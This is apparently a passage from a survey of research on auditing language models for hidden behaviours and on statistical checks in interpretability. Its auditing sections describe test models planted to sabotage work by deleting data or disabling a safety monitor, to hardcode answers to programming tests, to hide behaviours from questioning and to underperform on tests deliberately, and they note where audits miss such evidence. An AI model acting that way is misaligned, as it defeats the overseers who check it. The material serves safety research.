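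Interpretability tools did better on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder listed features for AI governance and criticism of governments, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with text completion and a helper, and in 15 with control of the opening words and a helper.

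The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting the hidden behaviour. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, they lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points.

Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, aren't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which auditors with only black-box access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

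### When a tool finds evidence and the agent doesn't use it

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output without running the agent, and found that several tools regularly exposed useful evidence that didn't lead to more successful audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents often neglect good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could choose the target model's opening words, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

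Noisy output also distracts agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty did even more harm. The steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then followed up.

An agent can fail to think of the right hypothesis even when it has the right evidence, and this is the most relevant cause here. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model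 growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which was exactly the hidden behaviour, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

A more capable agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the size of the gap may be due as much to Haiku 4.5 as to the tools. The result still matters for judging new interpretability tools, because an expert who already knows the hidden behaviour may see it in a tool's output even when that output is of little use to an auditor who doesn't.

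### Saboteurs among versions of Sonnet 4.5

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game that tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The game used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and two were benign. Including benign models is an improvement because it shows whether an auditor raises false alarms.

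An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human researcher then had two hours to classify the five models as saboteurs or benign, and got all five right. He estimated the probability that each model was trying to sabotage the company, giving every saboteur more than 97% and every benign model less than 50%.

The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated misbehaviour. The human auditor succeeded by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had made the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

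Averaging the results of many searches can hide a rare but conclusive finding, so it is better to pass the most striking individual results to the next stage along with the summary.

The game was also much easier than the one with the 52 errors. The human knew he was looking for saboteurs, so he had a given hypothesis to test on five models. The saboteurs had not been trained to evade an audit, and some stated their aim outright. However, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to identify.

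### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

In all these games, someone planted the behaviour, usually by fine-tuning a trained model on a narrow range of data. A fault that arises during ordinary training may leave much fainter traces.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that planting a behaviour can leave strong traces in a model's activations, even on text unrelated to the behaviour. They ran models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating the average into words gave tokens such as "Culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model answer a request for a joke with text about cakes. An agent given this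 information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits, learning a constant bias towards one topic because every training example shares it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the bias but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar concentration in the model's weights and uses it to isolate the behaviours planted in AuditBench's models.

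AuditBench's results also support the objection. Averaged over tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The easiest models had learned from documents. Text completion did especially well on them, and it closely resembles that training. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

One reply is to plant behaviours more realistically. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to give small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The team adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Even so, the training method strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk. Quirks were often harder to detect when the team had worked them into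 the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. Otherwise, no method made detection consistently easier or harder across quirks, tools and models.

Training a hidden behaviour into a model can also make that behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to answer only yes or no about whether to buy a car. When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reason, which made the hidden rule harder to discover. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 such models in a way that did less damage to their general abilities. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its hidden rule. They found a similar correlation in 19 of the models with harmless quirks. They therefore recommend checking that a test model not only has the planted behaviour but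 also keeps its general knowledge, converses normally, and has natural-looking reasoning and activations.

The success rate on planted behaviours therefore doesn't reliably estimate the success rate on natural ones, and it isn't strictly an upper limit either. Comparisons between tools are somewhat more reliable, but only if they hold across several ways of planting the behaviour, since interpretability tools helped on one type of model in AuditBench and hurt on others. Planted behaviours are still useful because they are the only ones for which researchers can count how often an audit fails.

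Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody planted. One of Anthropic's 2025 agents, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in testing, also noticed that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Researchers used natural-language readouts to trace Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian output to mismatched training data. Both cases show that these methods can work outside staged tests, but nobody knows how many other behaviours the audits missed.

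## Checking that a find is real and deciding when to stop

A search can also report something that isn't there. If a researcher tries enough candidates, some will look right by chance, and most ways of searching a large hypothesis space involve trying more candidates. Statisticians have good tools for this problem, but some versions in interpretability need other remedies.

### Twenty-four hits and four real effects

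Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model refuses some harmless requests, and tests 20,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for a link with refusal. The test has a false-positive rate of 0.001, so an unrelated feature passes one time in a thousand. Five features really are linked to refusal, and the test detects each of them 80% of the time, which statisticians call its power. On average, the screen produces

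$$19{,}995 \times 0.001 \approx 20 \text{ false hits and } 5 \times 0.8 = 4 \text{ true hits}.$$

Here, a feature that passes at the 0.001 level has an 83% chance of being a fluke, not 0.1%, because unrelated features outnumber real ones by about 4,000 to 1.

The researcher can then retest the 24 hits on fresh data, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 and the same power. About 0.2 false hits and 3.2 true ones would survive. The data must be fresh because all 24 features would pass again on the original data.

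A common alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of any false hit by the number of tests. For a 5% risk across 20,000 tests, the threshold is 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. This nearly eliminates false hits but also loses real ones. If the test statistic follows a bell curve and the test is one-sided, an effect with an 80% chance of passing at 0.001 has only a 26% chance of passing at the stricter threshold.

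| Procedure | False hits | True hits, out of 5 | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen at 0.001 | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| Screen, then retest at 0.01 on fresh data | 0.2 | 3.2 | 94% |
| Bonferroni, original data only | 0.05 | 1.3 | 96% |
| Bonferroni, original and fresh data combined | 0.05 | 3.4 | 99% |

The retest uses about 65% more data than the third row, so the last row gives Bonferroni the same amount of data as the retest. Bonferroni then does slightly better. The retest is still often the better choice in interpretability. It covers 24 features instead of 20,000, which saves a lot of computing if each test is an intervention on the network. The fresh data can also come from a different source, which guards against errors that no threshold can catch.

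Another option is to tolerate a known share of false hits. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives each feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no further information about the labels. A classifier then receives both. If a feature is unrelated to the labels, it and its copy should be equally likely to be the more useful one to the classifier, so the number of copies that are clearly more useful than their features estimates how many features clearly beat their copies by chance. With a target of 10% false hits, 129 of 512 features in a small language model passed as predictors of whether a film review was positive. The guarantee on false hits is approximate because the method models the features' activity as a bell curve, and some of these features are zero on most texts. It also covers only whether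 a feature predicts the label, not whether the model uses it.

### Tests that nobody counted

All of these corrections require the researcher to know how many tests they ran. But someone studying refusals might try three wordings of the prompt, three ways of measuring refusal and two ways of disabling a feature, then report the combination with the clearest result. If these 18 analyses were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, at least one would give a false positive 60% of the time. Real analyses of the same model overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. In the screen of 20,000 features, counting a feature as a hit if it passed any of the 18 analyses could raise the number of false hits from 20 to as many as 360.

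An honest researcher can fail to count a test, for example by dropping a metric because it "looked noisy". The simplest remedy is to log every analysis, including the abandoned ones, then choose one and repeat it on fresh data. Logging matters even more when an interpretability agent does the work, because it can try hundreds of variations overnight and report only the last.

### The dead salmon

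In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found statistically significant responses in parts of the salmon's brain. The researchers wanted to show that running thousands of tests at once without correcting for their number can produce false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and a deeper one. It reproduces the salmon result with BERT, a language model from 2018, after replacing all the model's weights with random numbers. Some directions in the random network's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. A Bonferroni correction should remove these correlations, since each is weak. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also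 predicted the sentiment better than chance. A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily remove that result, because the random network's activations still depend on the review's words and so carry information about it.

The right comparison in such cases is with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the whole method to $B$ randomised copies and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network:

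$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

The sentiment probe beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but it didn't do significantly better in any layer than it did in 20 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed this test in the middle layers, so the control doesn't reject every probe.

I would not conclude from the sentiment result that BERT fails to represent sentiment. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value of $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer fails at the 5% level if even one random network scores as well as the trained model. With 99 copies, the smallest possible value would be 0.01. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers.

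### Explanations as estimates

The broader proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which a researcher infers from a limited number of runs and should report with its uncertainty. To do this, the researcher states three things in advance: the questions that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. For a circuit, the questions might be what the network outputs when someone patches various edges. The allowed explanations are subsets of the edges, and the error is the difference between the circuit's predictions and the network's. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the smallest average error,

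$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question $q$ comes up and $D$ measures the error. If several incompatible explanations tie for the smallest error, the task is not identifiable, and more data of the same kind won't help.

This way of setting up the problem separates four faults that people tend to lump together:

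- The estimate varies with the data, the random seed or the settings, or nobody has corrected for multiple tests.
- Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher measured one thing and claimed another, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network uses it.

Corrections for multiple testing address only the first of these faults, and random networks help with the last. Several explanations may fit equally well because the method only makes predictions from activations, in which case it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. If they fit equally well because the network has redundant pathways, the researcher needs more targeted interventions.

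The proposal leaves the choice of questions to the researcher, so two people with different questions may get different best explanations. Its experiments cover only probes. The proposal is still useful because it makes people say what they compared their result with. *Interpretability As A Science* gives the example of apples, which may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruit. Similarly, an attention head may matter more than a random head but no more than other heads in the same layer.

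### Readable features in random transformers

The best-known example of a convincing result from random networks comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they had a language model explain 100 features from example texts. The language model was then given texts with certain words marked, and had to judge from the explanation whether the marked words activated the feature.

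In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the trained model received a new random input each time a word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore seem to require that a word has the same input each time, but not that the network is trained. This makes sense if a random transformer preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "trainers" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it in the output even if the network has learned nothing about the word.

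Heap and colleagues did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. Some features of the trained models responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. Average scores don't show this difference. Earlier results also limit the finding. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that such scores do separate trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues saw a larger gap in their smallest models too. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from chess-playing models after training.

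A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomised the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. It started each feature in a random direction and kept it close to that direction during training. These restricted autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones at producing readable features (0.87 versus 0.90) and detecting known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72). They did slightly better at editing facts, such as which country the model places Paris in (0.73 versus 0.72).

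This baseline is only partly random, because each feature could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score dropped to about 0.6, so training does seem to help with editing. The score for detecting concepts barely fell. They attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because some of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance. The problem with the 20,000 features also affects this benchmark score.

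They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Someone searching for an unexpected explanation therefore can't take good reconstruction as evidence that the dictionary contains the rare features.

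### Meanings that hold in one dataset

Fresh data can still mislead if they resemble the original data too closely. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset began with a date and were about historical events, and those from novels described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

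Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could have tested the "song" explanation on thousands of new Quora questions and confirmed it. The pattern was too detailed to be noise, so they might have taken it for what Olah and Jermyn call a signal of structure. But much of the structure came from the dataset.

The neuron wasn't a rare exception, since neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences strongly activated a neuron or a random direction, or were chosen at random. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly chosen sets.

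Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a direction's strongest examples can suggest a misleading pattern. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the strongest examples come from a different region for each dataset. Second, sentences that lie close together in that space tend to be similar, so the top ten usually share something whatever the direction represents. Third, people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions.

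Some directions did have a consistent meaning. For a small share of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more agreement than chance would produce. The lesson is to retest on text from another source and to look at moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

### Formal tests of six circuits

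Published circuits have had more scrutiny than most single features, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked how well six of them meet the ideal. They used three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse. The probability of doing better must lie within 0.1 of one half.
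- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's score should carry no information about how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random. This test uses a Bonferroni correction, since it covers every edge.

Two of the circuits came from short programs compiled into transformers, so their correct form was known. The others came from trained models.

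| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from the only full-sized language model, including the one for the sentence about John and Mary, failed every test. But Shi and colleagues also found that both matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit can fail the strict tests because it is incomplete or has a few edges too many, and still be roughly right. The Greater-Than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about half of its edges, and the John and Mary circuit did so after losing about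 a fifth.

Passing results also call for caution, because all three tests assume the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it. A circuit can pass because the test was too weak to find a fault. The Bonferroni correction makes the minimality test easier to pass, because it requires stronger evidence to declare an edge unnecessary. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. They found that they could remove a few edges from the Docstring circuit without harm, although it had passed the minimality test.

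### A checklist, in order

These checks work best in roughly the order below, because the early ones take little effort and can eliminate many candidates at once. Suppose a few features still seem to explain the refusals.

1. Repeat the whole search on copies of the network with random weights. Keep the record of which requests the trained model refused, and see whether features of the random copies predict it equally well. If they do, the hits probably reflect the wording of the requests. A feature that fails here may still matter to the model, but the search has given no evidence that training produced it.
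2. Try the simplest alternative. A list of medical words might predict refusals as well as the feature does. For an intervention, compare the feature with random directions of the same size, and a circuit with random circuits that have the same number of edges.
3. Fix the remaining candidates and the exact analysis, then test them on fresh data from a different source. New requests from the same collection are not enough.
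4. Write down a prediction of a new kind of result before running the experiment. It should say what will change, by roughly how much, what will stay the same, and which result would count as a failure. For example, weakening the feature should halve refusals of harmless medical questions but leave refusals of requests for weapons unchanged. Psychologists adopted the same practice, called preregistration, after many of their findings failed to replicate.
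5. Give the claim, the code and the log of abandoned analyses to someone who would enjoy refuting it.

The last step takes the most effort and is the hardest to replace. An outside team, Makelov and colleagues, raised the problem of dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues criticized that work in their reply but agreed that its examples had moved the field forward.

A critic may also test a claim on another network, and must then decide what should carry over. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of model, each trained from nine random starting points. In nearly every case these heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. Failing to find the same job at "head 3 of layer 4" in another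 model therefore doesn't refute the claim, though failing to find any head that does the job is much more serious if the original claim was about models of that kind.

### When to stop

When an explanation passes all five checks, competing explanations might pass them too, as in the tiny networks with tens of thousands of surviving explanations. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to keep searching.

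Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict the network, control it or make good decisions about it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, holding that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that there is a fact about which explanation best serves a given purpose.

The stricter view is that an explanation should describe what actually happens in the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which takes this side, warns that a useful rule of thumb may have little basis in reality. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a general argument for why good predictions can't settle the matter. Let $o$ be everything anyone has observed and $z$ the hidden mechanism. Any rule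 $q(z \mid o)$ for inferring the mechanism from the observations gives a complete model,

$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o),$$

and adding up over all possible mechanisms always gives back the same $p(o)$. Models that disagree completely about the mechanism can therefore predict the observations equally well.

The argument is correct, but researchers can keep adding new kinds of intervention on a network until two explanations predict different results. They can also settle some claims long before they know the full mechanism. For example, the effect of patching a particular head on a particular set of prompts has one definite value, even though there may be no definite answer to whether the head is "where the behaviour happens" if another pathway could do the same work.

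In practice, the choice between the two views depends on whether anyone will rely on the explanation outside the conditions of the tests. A pragmatist can state in advance the range of inputs and interventions the explanation has to cover and the acceptable error rate, then stop when the explanation meets that standard on fresh cases and beats the simple baseline. The acceptable error rate determines how many cases are needed. If an explanation makes no mistakes in $n$ independent trials, its true error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a claim of less than 1% error takes about 300 trials without a mistake. The work has to resume if someone wants to use the explanation outside the stated range.

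A stricter researcher can keep a list of rival explanations and stop only when every rival that differs in a way that matters has failed an experiment that the favoured explanation passed, and further attempts to think of rivals have stopped producing new ones. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough measure of how likely another attempt is to produce a new rival. If 20 independent attempts each propose a rival, and three of the proposals turn up only once, the chance that the next attempt will produce a new one is about 3/20, or 15%. The estimate covers only rivals that this kind of attempt could produce. A low figure from one language model may only mean that it repeats itself, so it helps to include people and different models. Even then, the correct explanation may be one that nobody has proposed, so the researcher can claim only that the favoured explanation has beaten every rival on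 a published list.

The pragmatic rule is enough for someone who wants to reduce needless refusals, since any mistake will show up in use and is easy to reverse. The stricter rule makes more sense for a claim that a model would behave well in a situation too dangerous to test. If two explanations both fit the evidence but predict different behaviour in that situation, the researcher should report both.
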